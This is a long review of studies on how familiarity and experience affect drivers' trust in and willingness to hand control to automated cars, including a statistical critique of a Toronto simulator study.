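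Trust fell after the first request and after the malfunction, and recovered both times once the car had driven without trouble for a while. It did not recover after the second request. That could mean that repeated requests reduce trust, which would matter at Level 3, where requests are part of normal use. But the final rating came soon after the request, and it used a seven-item questionnaire, while the two ratings before it used five items. The longer questionnaire may have lowered scores slightly, since drivers who had no malfunction also gave slightly lower ratings the previous time they filled it in. On the longer questionnaire, both groups still reported more trust at the end of the experiment than after their practice drives.

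The second experiment, with 47 participants, tested whether an explanation helps. Before driving, about half of the participants learned that reflections from a large white surface, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and they saw in practice how the car would respond by stopping at the roadside. The rest were told only that the car had a safe mode. Both groups started with an average trust of 4.85. After the practice drives, it was 5.19 among those who had the explanation and 5.33 among the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

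The experiment therefore does not confirm that warnings lower trust, although the difference is in the same direction as in Hergeth and colleagues' experiment and the groups were too small to reveal a modest effect. The content of the warning may also matter. Hergeth and colleagues' drivers learned that the car would sometimes need them to act, whereas the Ulm drivers learned about a fault that the car would deal with by itself, which is less worrying.

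The explanation did affect how drivers responded to the malfunction. Among drivers who had not heard it, trust dropped from 5.60 to 5.13 before recovering to 5.55. Among those who had, trust went from 5.75 to 5.67 and then to 5.83, with no significant fall. Knowing a limit in advance may therefore make drivers' trust steadier rather than lower. They might be less eager to hand over control on the first day, but also less likely to give up on the automation after its first failure.

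If drivers learn caution from a car's shortcomings, those who move from a good system to a worse one should become less comfortable. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues looked for this effect among 20 drivers in a large moving simulator at the University of Iowa. Each person took two half-hour drives. On one, the car handled roadworks, missing lane lines and a sharp curve by itself. On the other, it issued a takeover request ten seconds before each one. Some drivers used the more capable system first and others used it second. Each driver rated their comfort 18 times in total, including ratings from the practice drive.

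Neither the order of the drives nor the capability of the system had a significant effect on comfort. Some drivers were comfortable from the start, some became comfortable after a few ratings, and others grew more comfortable gradually over the whole session. Only one driver's comfort declined for a time, towards the end of a first drive with the less capable system.

This is weak evidence against the view that familiarity makes drivers more cautious. Twenty drivers are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers asked about comfort between events, when the car was driving normally. The system also always gave a warning in time, so no driver saw it fail without notice. Schwarz and colleagues also timed how quickly drivers handed control back to the car after a prompt, which is a closer measure of willingness than a comfort rating. The average was 5.3 seconds after they excluded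 waits longer than 20 seconds as outliers. Some of those waits may have come from the drivers least willing to hand over control.

### Learning which situations the car can handle

Calibration can lower trust in some situations and raise it in others, and a single rating would hide these changes. Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, asked about trust in 12 situations separately. Their 106 participants worked for Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch road authority, which also funded the study. None had driven or ridden in a Level 2 car before. Each drove two cars, from Tesla, Mercedes or Volvo, for about 20 minutes on a motorway, an urban road and a rural road, with an expert in the passenger seat.

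The participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the car to handle each situation without them needing to take over. This wording makes the ratings more relevant to willingness to share control than a general trust score would be. The table lists the eight situations in which the researchers reported a change.

| Situation on the motorway | Before driving | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
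| Keeping lane and distance in average traffic | 4.21 | 4.62 | 4.43 |
| The car in front brakes hard | 3.49 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| A curve | 3.63 | 2.81 | 2.52 |
| The lane ends and the car must merge | 2.93 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
| A deer crosses the road | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Driving at night | 3.61 | 3.28 | 3.26 |
| Heavy rain | 2.96 | 2.57 | 2.71 |
| Following a motorcycle | 3.50 | 3.43 | 3.15 |

Immediately after the drive, trust had risen in two situations and fallen in five. Trust in the car's ability to follow a motorcycle did not fall until the two-week rating. The result for rain is doubtful because the overall test for a difference between the three ratings did not meet the researchers' strict threshold. Trust fell most for curves, where these cars sometimes drifted out of their lane and most participants saw it happen.

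This is the best evidence that new users start with inflated expectations and then correct them. Most of the changes brought drivers' expectations closer to what the cars could do. The cars were good at keeping their distance, but none could merge by itself or detect a deer. Most of the changes also lasted at least two weeks. The exceptions were the ratings for rain and for ordinary lane and distance keeping, which after two weeks no longer differed significantly from those before the drive. The changes lasted better than in Beggiato's study of adaptive cruise control, where drivers forgot limits they had read about but never encountered, although two weeks is a much shorter test.

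The average across all 12 situations, calculated from the reported scores, fell only from 3.29 before the drive to 3.10 just after it. Whether the average rises or falls depends on which situations the researchers included. Drivers encounter ordinary traffic far more often than deer, so a driver whose opinions changed in this way might well hand over control for more of a motorway trip than before, while taking it back at every sharp bend.

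It is less clear that driving produced the change, because the event opened with a presentation on partial automation and the expert explained the functions during the drive. Participants did not encounter a deer or drive at night, so their lower trust in those situations must have come from something they heard or worked out. Walker and colleagues suggest that experience helps drivers make better inferences about unfamiliar situations. A simpler explanation is that the expert told them about those situations. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations, and recommend that buyers try a Level 2 car with somebody who knows it well. The study therefore supports driving with instruction, but most people get to know a car without it.

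### Teaching drivers the limits of driver assistance

If knowing a system's limits makes drivers cautious, teaching them those limits should change how they use it on the road. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, trained 36 middle-aged and older drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping, randomly assigning 12 to each of three kinds of training. One group read extracts from owners' manuals. Another used a tablet to study a short illustrated summary of what the systems can and cannot do. The third practised in a simulator with eight situations the systems cannot handle, such as fog, a closed lane or a motorcycle riding off-centre. Within a week, each participant drove a real car for about 37 minutes, mostly on motorways, with an experimenter on board to answer questions.

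All three groups learned a good deal. The manual group's scores rose by 28 percentage points on true-or-false questions and 49 points on multiple-choice questions, and the group kept most of the gain after the road drive.

The drivers who had studied the summary of limits then switched on lane keeping 1.40 times as often as the manual group, and adaptive cruise control 1.45 times as often. At first sight this contradicts the view that familiarity makes drivers more cautious, since the drivers with the clearest account of the limits used the automation more.

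But the number of activations is a poor measure of willingness. A driver who leaves cruise control on for a whole motorway trip activates it once, while a driver who cancels it whenever a lorry cuts in may activate it ten times and use it for less of the trip. There are hints that something like this happened. Spells of cruise control tended to get longer as the drive went on in the manual group, but not in the summary group. Spells of lane keeping were also about 24 seconds shorter in the summary group, although that difference was not statistically significant. Drivers in the summary group may have been both more willing to use the systems and quicker to take back control, but the figures for total time in automation, which would settle the question, are missing.

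The study also had no untrained group. Owners' manuals describe limits too, so Zhang and colleagues compared ways of teaching the limits but did not test whether teaching them has an effect. They cite a 2024 study by Singer and colleagues in which accurate training made drivers overconfident because it emphasized what the system could do. What drivers learn about a system may therefore matter more than their level of familiarity with it.

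Few buyers get the kind of lesson that produces caution in experiments. Zhang and colleagues visited dealerships and found that dealers did not consistently teach buyers about automated features when handing over a new car. They also found that manuals from 12 carmakers used different names for the same function and gave different speed ranges for it. Most owners probably learn instead from their own trips, which are nearly always uneventful, and this may be why long-term users so often come to trust their cars too much.

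### Easier takeovers and harder ones

A driver who finds it hard to take back control from the car has a reason not to hand it over. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024) covers 304 takeovers by 104 people who wore virtual-reality headsets in a driving simulator in Toronto. In about half, the car met a hazard, such as a broken-down vehicle, and asked the driver to take over. In the rest, drivers took back control by choice.

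Ansar and Farooq analysed how quickly drivers responded in the requested takeovers and reported the results as hazard ratios, which compare how fast an event tends to happen in two groups. A ratio of 2 means that an event that has not happened yet is twice as likely to happen in the next instant in one group as in the other. The researchers coded a safe takeover as 1 and an unsafe one as 0, so a ratio above 1 is the better outcome. The ratios are easy to misread because the researchers also write about the "hazard" of an unsafe takeover.

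Ansar and Farooq found that drivers who had been through a transfer of control before had a hazard ratio of 2.34 for a safe, timely takeover, which was statistically significant. Familiarity with automated vehicles had a ratio of 1.48, which was not significant even at the looser 90% level. According to the paper's abstract, both reduce the risk of unsafe takeovers, but only the result for earlier takeover experience is reliable enough to use. A neural network they fitted also linked familiarity to safe, timely takeovers, but on new data it ranked pairs of takeovers correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

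The researchers also defined "safe" narrowly, as a response within 3.55 seconds. They set this limit by multiplying the average response time of 2.63 seconds by 1.35, to allow for participants expecting a request. They left out takeovers that ended in a crash. The result therefore shows that practised drivers respond faster, but not necessarily that they have fewer accidents.

Drivers also rated their mental workload after each scenario. According to the abstract, familiarity and experience reduced workload in voluntary takeovers and had no significant effect in requested ones, but the paper's regression results are different. In those results, a positive number means a higher workload. Experience here means having ridden in an automated shuttle, because this part of the analysis does not include previous transfers of control.

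| Driver's background | Voluntary takeovers | Requested takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar with automated vehicles | −0.059 (not significant) | +0.104 |
| Has ridden in an automated shuttle | −0.153 | +0.248 |

Only the shuttle riders had a clearly lower workload when they took over by choice. When the car requested the takeover, both familiar drivers and shuttle riders found it more demanding than other drivers did.

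Ansar and Farooq say only that familiarity did not help, and they do not explain why it would make things worse. People who have ridden in a shuttle may have learned that an automated vehicle needs nothing from them, so a sudden request startles them more. Or familiar drivers may know more about what can go wrong. The figures are less certain than they look, because each person contributed about three takeovers and the regression has no term for the individual driver. Still, they give some reason to think that familiarity could make drivers more wary of Level 3 in particular, where they cannot choose when the car will ask them to take over. A 2023 study from the same laboratory examined the separate question of whether such drivers hand over control less often.

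### The national trend

Americans have become more cautious about driverless cars. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that the share of drivers who would be at least somewhat comfortable in a fully self-driving robotaxi fell between 2019 and 2025. Comfort with owning a fully self-driving car also fell after 2020, when the survey first asked about it. Comfort with driverless trains and subways rose over the same period, so Americans' doubts are about automation on the road rather than automation in general.

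The shift in preferences towards Level 2 was modest, since between 20% and 26% of drivers chose it depending on the year. Level 2 was the most stable choice among people who answered both early and late in the period, and just over half of those who first preferred it did so again. Of the drivers who first chose Level 3, 41.4% later chose a lower level and 22.9% a higher one, although chance could explain some of this difference too.

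Other results in the same survey do not fit the cautious view well. Every concern the Foundation asked about became less common for Level 2, the kind of automation Americans are most likely to have used. In 2025, 47.2% of drivers were very or extremely concerned that a Level 2 system might malfunction, compared with 80.6% for Level 5, which nobody can buy. If using automation generally made people wary, concern about Level 2 should have grown as it became more widespread.

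The direction of change also depends on the survey and the years compared. In AAA's separate poll, the share of drivers who would trust a self-driving vehicle rose from 9% in 2024 to 13% in 2025, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025). The share who were nervous about riding in one fell from 66% to 61%, according to FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

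None of these trends can show how experience affects an individual, because a national average combines people who have gained experience and people who have not. In a hypothetical group of 100 drivers, each rates their comfort with robotaxis out of 100. Over a few years, five of them ride in one, and each becomes 20 points more comfortable. The other 95 only read about robotaxis driving past stopped school buses, and each becomes 2 points less comfortable. The average falls by 0.9 points, even though everyone who rode in a robotaxi became more comfortable. The same fall could happen if riding made people less comfortable or had no effect.

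The AAA Foundation's figures cannot distinguish between these possibilities, even for the people who answered twice, because their opinions may have changed due to the news, a new car or getting older. To measure the effect of experience, researchers would have to record which automation each driver had used, follow the same drivers over time, and compare them with similar people who had not used it.

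## The view that familiarity marks drivers who were already willing

People who have used automation also differ in other ways from people who have not. Someone who loves new technology is more likely to read about self-driving cars, pay for lane centring and sign up for a simulator study. That person was probably more willing than most to let a car drive even before doing any of these things. A survey would then show that people who are familiar with self-driving cars are more willing to share control, even if familiarity had never changed anybody's mind.

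Researchers call this self-selection, because people sort themselves into the familiar group. Sometimes willingness leads to familiarity (reverse causation), as when a driver who likes the idea of a self-driving car goes looking for one to try. In other cases a confounder, such as enthusiasm for gadgets, makes a person both familiar and willing. Either way, giving other drivers more information or practice would not make them more willing to hand over control.

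Self-selection is mainly an alternative explanation that researchers must use data to rule out. Some researchers argue for part of it, that people judge self-driving cars by attitudes they already have towards technology and driving. None of the researchers cited below argues that familiarity has no effect.

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 drivers are enthusiasts. 80% of the enthusiasts and 30% of the rest would hand over control, and owning driver assistance has no effect on their willingness. If 60% of the enthusiasts and 10% of the rest buy a car with driver assistance, 60% of owners are willing to hand over control, compared with 35% of non-owners. That gap of 25 points is close to the smallest gap in trust that AAA found between owners and non-owners. If only 20% of the enthusiasts buy such a car, and the rest still buy at 10%, the gap shrinks to about 8 points. Self-selection can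 therefore explain a large gap only if enthusiasm strongly influences who gets the technology.

### How drivers come to own driver assistance

Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, surveyed 3,466 American drivers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. Of these, 2,267 had bought a car with some driver assistance in the previous five years. The first three rows below cover buyers whose cars had adaptive cruise control, and the last two cover all buyers.

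| Adaptive cruise control | New-car buyers | Used-car buyers |
|---|---|---|
| It influenced the decision to buy the car | 52% | 45% |
| Earlier use of it influenced the decision | 21% | 17% |
| Buyer chose the highest rating for own understanding | 44% | 38% |
| Average score on a true-or-false test | 64.7% | 65.1% |
| Buyer agrees that it can be trusted | 79% | 79% |

About half of these buyers chose their car partly for its adaptive cruise control, so there is clearly some self-selection. Many of the others got the system with a car they wanted for different reasons. Enthusiasm probably mattered more when AAA ran its early surveys. Greenwood and Baldwin (2022) point out in *Preferred Sources of Information, Knowledge, and Acceptance of Automated Vehicle Systems* that most carmakers still charged extra for driver assistance in 2018.

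If owners trusted the system mainly because they were enthusiasts who had sought it out, used-car buyers should trust it slightly less, since fewer of them chose their car for it. The same share of both groups trusted it, although new-car buyers were slightly more likely to agree strongly that they trusted it. This is a weak test because the groups differed by only seven points in how often the system influenced the purchase. Everyone in the survey had also driven a car with some automation in the previous three months, so Mason and colleagues could not compare them with drivers who had no experience of automation.

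For about one in five new-car buyers, experience with automation came before the purchase and contributed to it. A driver might try adaptive cruise control in a hire car, like it, buy a car that has it and then use it every day. Her first experience made her willing to buy the car, which then gave her more experience. A survey taken after the purchase would show that she was experienced and willing, but not how much her experience and willingness had contributed to each other.

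### Liking a system and having used it

In *Acceptance of Vehicle Automation*, Lee, Seppelt and colleagues (2019) surveyed 3,505 American adults and found four significant predictors of accepting automated driving: being younger, having more education, liking the driver assistance they already used, and seeing themselves as early adopters of technology.

People who call themselves early adopters are saying that they readily take up new things, so their acceptance of automated cars is unsurprising. The result for driver assistance looks more like evidence that experience matters, but liking a system is different from having used it. Two neighbours might use lane centring in the same model of car on the same commute for a year, and one might find it restful while the other dislikes how it tugs at the wheel. If the first is also readier to accept a self-driving car, the amount of experience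 cannot be the reason, because both have the same amount.

A driver who likes her car's automation might do so because of a year of good drives, which would support the view that experience makes drivers more willing when the car performs well. Or she might have been fond of gadgets before she bought the car. Lee, Seppelt and colleagues measured liking and acceptance in the same survey, so their result fits both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what she thought of automation before her first drive.

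Owning a car with automated features is an even less reliable sign that a driver has experience with them. In Mason and colleagues' survey, 8% of buyers whose cars had adaptive cruise control said they never used it.

### Feeling knowledgeable and being knowledgeable

In 2018, Greenwood and Baldwin asked 404 drivers for the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a car that drives the whole trip). At 3, the car helps while the driver remains in control, and at 4 it takes over completely at times. Men averaged 3.4 and women 2.9. The researchers then gave everyone four true-or-false statements about driver assistance, such as whether lane keeping works well on roads without lane markings. Men scored no better than women, and scores did not differ significantly between age groups.

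According to the paper's abstract, men reported a greater understanding of vehicle automation, but the researchers measured something closer to a self-image. Participants chose which of six fictional characters best matched their approach to technology. The characters ranged from Roberta, who runs a technology firm, drives a Tesla and often rides in her company's self-driving car, to Ralph, a plumber who keeps his mobile phone in the glove box of his truck and rarely turns it on. Men placed themselves slightly nearer to Roberta, averaging 3.7 out of 6 to women's 3.4. Test scores were highest among people who chose characters in the middle of the range, so those who felt most sophisticated did not know the most. The test was crude, though, because it had only four true-or-false statements, and somebody who guesses will get two right on average.

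When a study measures familiarity by asking people how much they know, a confident answer may reflect enthusiasm for technology as well as knowledge. If so, self-rated knowledge and willingness are linked partly because both reflect that enthusiasm. Mason and colleagues found a similar mismatch when new-car buyers rated their understanding higher than used-car buyers did but scored the same on the test.

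Research on other new technologies has produced similar findings. *The Influence of Feelings While Driving Regular Cars* (Raue, D'Ambrosio and colleagues, 2019) summarises earlier work in which people who thought they knew more about a technology saw less risk and more benefit in it and were more likely to accept it. Knowledge measured by tests had mixed effects.

DeGuzman and Donmez (2021) measured drivers' knowledge of driver assistance systems separately from their general tendency to believe that the systems could do things. Among people who did not own the systems, those who knew more trusted them less, while those who tended to credit them with more abilities trusted them more. Neither measure was related to trust among owners. A survey that asked non-owners only how much they knew could mix the well informed with the optimistic, whose trust differs in opposite directions. The result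 for tested knowledge also suggests that enthusiasm is not the only reason people learn about automation. If it were, the best-informed non-owners should have trusted it most.

Feeling knowledgeable could still matter in itself, since a driver who believes she understands the car may hand over control more readily even if she is wrong. Greenwood and Baldwin think people who feel they understand automation will be more likely to adopt it. But their evidence is that men scored higher than women on both self-image and acceptance, which does not show that the individuals who felt most sophisticated accepted the most automation.

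### Attitudes that people bring with them

Tennant, Stares and Howard (2019) argue in *Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles* that people make sense of an unfamiliar technology by connecting it with something they already know. They call this anchoring. A person might anchor self-driving cars to technology in general or to everyday experience of driving among other people.

A survey in the summer of 2016 reached 11,827 drivers in 11 European countries. It combined answers to several questions into a score from 1 (sceptical of autonomous vehicles) to 5 (enthusiastic). In every country, people who were optimistic about technology in general scored higher, and people who enjoyed driving scored lower. Each extra point of optimism on a five-point scale went with a score 0.36 points higher in Belgium and 0.16 points higher in Poland.

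The drivers' scores also rose with the technology in their cars in all 11 countries. The researchers' technology scale counted both the features people had and the ones they would have liked, so this is not clear evidence for the effect of prior experience. Somebody with an old car could score points for wanting adaptive cruise control without ever having used it. The scale therefore combines experience of automation with desire for it, which a test of self-selection needs to separate.

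Even so, general optimism about technology is unlikely to explain the whole link. Across all the countries, optimism had a correlation of 0.255 with views of autonomous vehicles and 0.134 with the in-car technology scale. If optimism alone linked the in-car scale to views of autonomous vehicles, the correlation between them should be about 0.03, the product of those two figures, but it was 0.238. A more specific enthusiasm for automated cars could still explain much of the difference, especially as the in-car scale includes wanting the features. Optimism, enjoyment of driving and the other factors that Tennant and colleagues considered explained between 13% and 31% of the variation in views, depending on the country, leaving most of it unexplained.

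Raue and colleagues likewise argue that people with little experience of automation rely on their feelings about ordinary driving. In their survey of 1,484 people, however, those who enjoyed driving trusted self-driving cars more. Existing feelings mattered in both surveys, but the results differ on whether a love of driving makes people more or less favourable to self-driving cars.

In the largest test, *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, Saravanos (2026) analysed answers from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries. He counted how many of nine driver assistance systems each person had used and compared this with several attitudes as predictors of intention to use a Level 3 car. The coefficient was only 0.028 for experience, compared with 0.382 for expecting the car to be useful and 0.331 for believing that people who matter to the respondent would approve.

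Self-selection would produce this result. If enthusiasts accumulate driver assistance, the number of systems they have used should add little to the prediction of willingness once the model includes their attitudes. But the coefficient would also be small if using driver assistance had persuaded people that automation is useful, because their attitudes would then mediate the effect of experience on willingness. The model has no path from experience to attitudes, so it cannot estimate that effect. The count is also a rough measure of experience with sharing control, because it includes blind-spot monitoring and drowsiness detection, which do not drive the car.

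People's answers about usefulness, enjoyment, social approval and intention were so closely related that Saravanos thinks they may partly reflect one broad, favourable attitude to these cars. The self-selection view depends on people having such an attitude before they use any automation, but the survey cannot show whether they did.

### Who takes part in studies

Recruitment can bring in even more enthusiasts. TRL, a British transport research organisation, surveyed 233 people and found that 81% were open to the idea of using an autonomous vehicle, according to Road Safety GB's *81% ‘open’ to the idea of autonomous vehicles*. About 64% had registered for a driverless-vehicle trial. TRL's chief scientist, Alan Stevens, called the sample "relatively small and self-selecting". Views were still positive when the people who had registered were excluded, so they alone did not produce the favourable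 result. But this left only about 84 people, who had also chosen to answer a survey about driverless vehicles.

Researchers can create an apparent link between familiarity and willingness by combining groups they recruited differently. People who register for a trial, for example, probably know more about driverless vehicles than other people do and are keener on them. If researchers combine them with people recruited another way, those who know more will look more willing, even if knowledge makes no difference within either group. A sample full of enthusiasts overstates the public's willingness, but doesn't by itself create this link.

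TRL also helped run GATEway, a trial in which members of the public could walk up and ride in a driverless vehicle (TRL, 2018). People who disliked the idea did not have to ride, so the riders' opinions have the same weakness as those from the Las Vegas shuttle.

Such recruitment is common. Tennant and colleagues reviewed 58 surveys and found that 25 of the 28 academic ones were online, with respondents from crowdsourcing sites, market research panels or informal samples. One French team used mailing lists for people interested in ergonomics, psychology and engineering, and said this might have biased its results. In *How does the setup of sample collection influence survey results*, Wörle, Kostorz and colleagues compared German surveys about shared autonomous minibuses and found that recruitment methods can bias results.

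### What self-selection cannot explain

Drivers who are keen on automation before a study are usually still keen at the end, so their initial enthusiasm cannot explain why their answers change. The Dutch road authority's employees came to trust a Level 2 car's braking more and its steering on curves less. It is hard to explain both changes by the kind of person who volunteers. Self-selection also does not easily explain why the drivers in the IIHS study took their hands off the wheel more often after a month with the same Volvo.

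Studies that question the same people twice have a different weakness, because answers can change without any new experience of the car. Tennant and colleagues asked drivers how comfortable they would be using an autonomous car, and asked again at the end of the questionnaire. Average comfort rose from 3.54 to 3.74 on a seven-point scale, although the drivers had not encountered such a car in between. That is about 3% of the scale's range, roughly the same as the rise after the ten-minute automated drive in the Florida simulator study. The samples and questions were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But it shows that thinking about the subject for a few minutes can change people's answers by as much as a short drive appeared to.

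Random assignment, as in Hergeth and colleagues' experiment with warnings about takeover requests, deals with both problems, because it spreads enthusiasts across the groups and everyone answers the same questions. Self-selection still limits how widely the results apply, because everyone in an experiment has agreed to take part. A driver who would never volunteer to sit in an automated car might respond to the same warning by refusing to hand over control.

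## What drivers did when they could hand over control in a simulator

Most of the evidence linking familiarity with willingness comes from questionnaires, where a liking for technology can influence the answers about both. Observing what drivers do removes part of this problem. In *Driver Heterogeneity in Willingness to Give Control to Conditional Automation*, Ansar, Alsaleh and Farooq (2023) let people driving a simulated Level 3 car in Toronto choose whether to hand over control, then examined whether that choice was associated with familiarity with self-driving cars or earlier experience of handing over.

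### Sixty-eight drivers and sixteen scenarios

Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sat at a driving rig. The simulated car could drive itself, and participants decided whether and when to hand over control. Each drive lasted about five minutes. The researchers varied four conditions: clear weather or rain, day or night, light or heavy traffic, and with or without a secondary task, which was either reading a virtual newspaper or playing a maze game on a virtual phone. This gave 16 scenarios, and each ran between 8 and 14 times.

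The data came from two rounds. In the first, 47 people each received four random scenarios, some about handing over control and others about taking it back, which produced about 90 drives in which the driver could hand over. In the second, 21 more people drove only hand-over scenarios and added 82 drives, for a total of 172 drives by 68 people. Students made nearly 70% of the drives and people over 40 made less than 9%, so the group was not typical of motorists.

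Drivers handed over control in 129 of the 172 drives, or 75%. In the other 43, they drove by hand throughout. The same people would probably hand over control less often on a real road, because a simulated crash can't injure anyone and trying the automation is the interesting part of a simulator visit.

An earlier pilot in the same simulator produced a much lower figure. Djavadian, Farooq and colleagues (2019), in *Virtual Immersive Reality based Analysis of Behavioral Responses*, had 17 graduate students and staff of the laboratory drive through downtown Toronto and also ride through it in a fully automated car. Asked after each pair of trips which they preferred, participants chose the automated car in 19 of 43 comparisons (44%). Those who preferred to drive said they felt more in control. Participants in the pilot were choosing whether to be a passenger for the whole trip, whereas drivers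 in the later experiment counted as willing even if they handed over control for only the last two minutes. The difference between the results fits AAA's finding that many more people expect to feel safe in a self-driving car if they can take over.

### What "experience" meant

Ansar and colleagues recorded whether each driver was familiar with self-driving cars and whether they had "giveAway experience before". They don't explain how they measured familiarity or define "giveAway experience", which could mean having used automation in a real car or having handed over control earlier in the simulator.

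Experience of "giveAway" situations probably means earlier simulated drives in which the driver handed over control, because "GiveAway" is the researchers' own label for such drives. The pilot's questionnaire covered years of driving and use of navigation devices but listed no question about past use of automation. In their 2024 takeover study, Ansar and Farooq also recorded earlier transfers of control separately from rides in an automated shuttle.

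The numbers are also consistent with this reading. Drivers with experience made 86 of the drives, and drivers without it made the other 86. If people counted as experienced once they had handed over control in the simulator, the 86 drives without experience would be 68 first drives, one for each participant, and 18 later drives by people who had so far refused. The data include 43 refusals, so this is plausible, but it doesn't prove that experience was counted this way.

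If experience did mean an earlier hand-over in the simulator, self-selection can bias the comparison during the experiment itself, because keen drivers are more likely to hand over on their first drive and so join the experienced group. As an invented example, suppose 50 keen drivers hand over 90% of the time and 50 reluctant ones 60% of the time, regardless of experience, and each person drives twice. Of the 75 people who hand over on the first drive, 78% do so again on the second. Across all drives by people who had not yet handed over, the figure is 73%. The experienced group therefore looks five percentage points more willing, even though nobody's willingness has changed.

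### The raw comparison

The table compares drives by the driver's background and, for scale, by whether there was a secondary task.

| Factor | Handed over, with the factor | Handed over, without it | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier hand-over experience | 79.1% of 86 drives | 72.1% of 86 drives | 1.46 (0.73 to 2.95) |
| Familiar with self-driving cars | 75.5% of 139 drives | 75.8% of 33 drives | 0.99 (0.41 to 2.39) |
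| Secondary task | 81.7% of 93 drives | 68.4% of 79 drives | 2.07 (1.02 to 4.20) |

Ansar and colleagues do not report the odds ratios in the last column, which are calculations from their percentages. Drivers with experience handed over in 68 drives and refused in 18, so their odds of handing over were 68/18, or 3.78. The odds for drivers without experience were 62/24, or 2.58. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.46. To get the interval, take the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and convert back. The standard error is √(1/68 + 1/18 + 1/62 + 1/24), or 0.36. (These counts add up to 130 hand-overs, one more than the researchers' total, which makes no practical difference.)

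The calculation treats every drive as independent, but each person made two or three drives on average, and somebody who refuses once is likely to refuse again. The 172 drives therefore contain less information than 172 drives by different people would, so the true intervals are probably wider.

Familiar and unfamiliar drivers handed over control almost equally often. This is no evidence that familiarity makes drivers more willing or more cautious, and only weak evidence that it makes no difference. With only 33 drives by unfamiliar people, perhaps a dozen individuals, the interval is consistent with familiar drivers handing over anywhere between about 56% and 88% of the time. Drivers with earlier experience of automation handed over seven percentage points more often, but that gap could easily be chance. Ansar and colleagues nonetheless write that both experience and familiarity influenced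 drivers' choices.

### Three models of the choice

Ansar and colleagues fitted three statistical models that account for several factors at once, because raw percentages can be misleading if, for example, familiar drivers happened to get more night drives.

The simplest model is a binary logit. It gives each drive a score, which is a constant plus the coefficients of the factors that apply, and treats that score as the logarithm of the odds that the driver hands over control. The probability of handing over is 1/(1 + e^−score), and a factor's odds ratio is e^coefficient. A coefficient's t-value is the coefficient divided by its standard error, and a t-value above about 1.96 or below about −1.96 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

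The model includes locus of control, the psychologist Julian Rotter's term for whether people believe that they control events in their lives or that outside forces do. Scores run from 0 to 13, with higher scores meaning a stronger belief in outside forces. The model subtracts 0.20 from a constant of 2.33 for each point. A driver with 5 points and none of the model's other characteristics has a total of 1.33, which means a 79% chance of handing over control. In both the pilot and the later experiment, people who felt in control of events were readier to let the car drive, although some researchers had expected them to keep control.

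A mixed logit model lets the strength of a factor vary from person to person. A latent-class model assumes that drivers belong to hidden groups, each with its own coefficients, and estimates the groups and coefficients together. The researchers' latent-class model had two groups, "internalizers" and "externalizers", with membership depending on locus of control, and allowed for variation within each group.

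The table gives the coefficients for familiarity and experience, with t-values in brackets. A dash means that the researchers did not include the factor.

| Model | Familiarity | Experience, in drivers with a college education | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary logit | – | 1.92 (2.14) | 172.6 |
| Mixed logit | – | 1.88 (1.82) | 175.8 |
| Latent class, externalizers | – | 2.15 (2.46) | 181.5 for both groups together |
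| Latent class, internalizers | 16.6 (13.5) | – | |

A dash suggests that a factor was not statistically significant, because Ansar and colleagues mainly kept factors that were. Familiarity does not appear in either model that covers all the drivers together, as the raw percentages would lead one to expect. Experience appears only in combination with education, for drivers who had handed over control before and whose highest qualification was a college diploma.

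### Experience among college-educated drivers

The combined factor raises the score of the driver in the example from 1.33 to 3.25, and her chance of handing over control from 79% to 96%. The odds ratio is e^1.92, or about 6.8, although the paper gives 6.92. Ansar and colleagues describe drivers with this factor as 6.92 times more likely to hand over control, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. In the example, the factor makes handing over only about 1.2 times as likely.

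There are good reasons to doubt the result. Ansar and colleagues don't explain why experience would matter only to people with a college diploma. They also don't report how many combinations of characteristics they tested. Their summary of the data lists 12 characteristics of drivers and drives, which can form 66 pairs, and more if each level of education or class of licence counts separately. If they had tested 66 pairs and none had any real effect, about three would still have passed the 5% test by chance.

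The group is also small, since people with a college education made only 32 of the 172 drives and those who also had experience made fewer. College-educated drivers as a whole handed over control in 71.9% of their drives, slightly less often than average. If those with experience were unusually willing to hand over, the rest must have been unusually reluctant, and the result may come from a few people on their first drive.

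Repeated drives by the same person weaken the result further. The paper's figures for the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that depends on the number of observations, are correct only if that number was 172 drives for the binary and latent-class models and 68 people for the mixed model. Only the mixed model, therefore, seems to have accounted for several drives coming from the same person, and in that model the t-value for experience falls to 1.82, below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

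### A coefficient of 16.6

In the latent-class model, the coefficient for familiarity among internalizers is 16.6, which means an odds ratio of about 16 million. That is implausibly large for an effect of a driver's background. Such a coefficient usually arises when everyone with some characteristic in a small group identified by the model made the same choice. A larger coefficient then always fits the data better, so the software keeps increasing it until it reaches a stopping rule. The estimate is therefore little guide to the strength of the effect, and its t-value is no more reliable.

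The coefficient for doing a secondary task at night, in the same group, suggests the same problem. Its estimate is also 16.6 and its t-value is also 13.5. Two unrelated factors are very unlikely to produce identical figures by chance. Either the software inflated both coefficients because the data could not constrain them, or somebody copied one line of the table into another.

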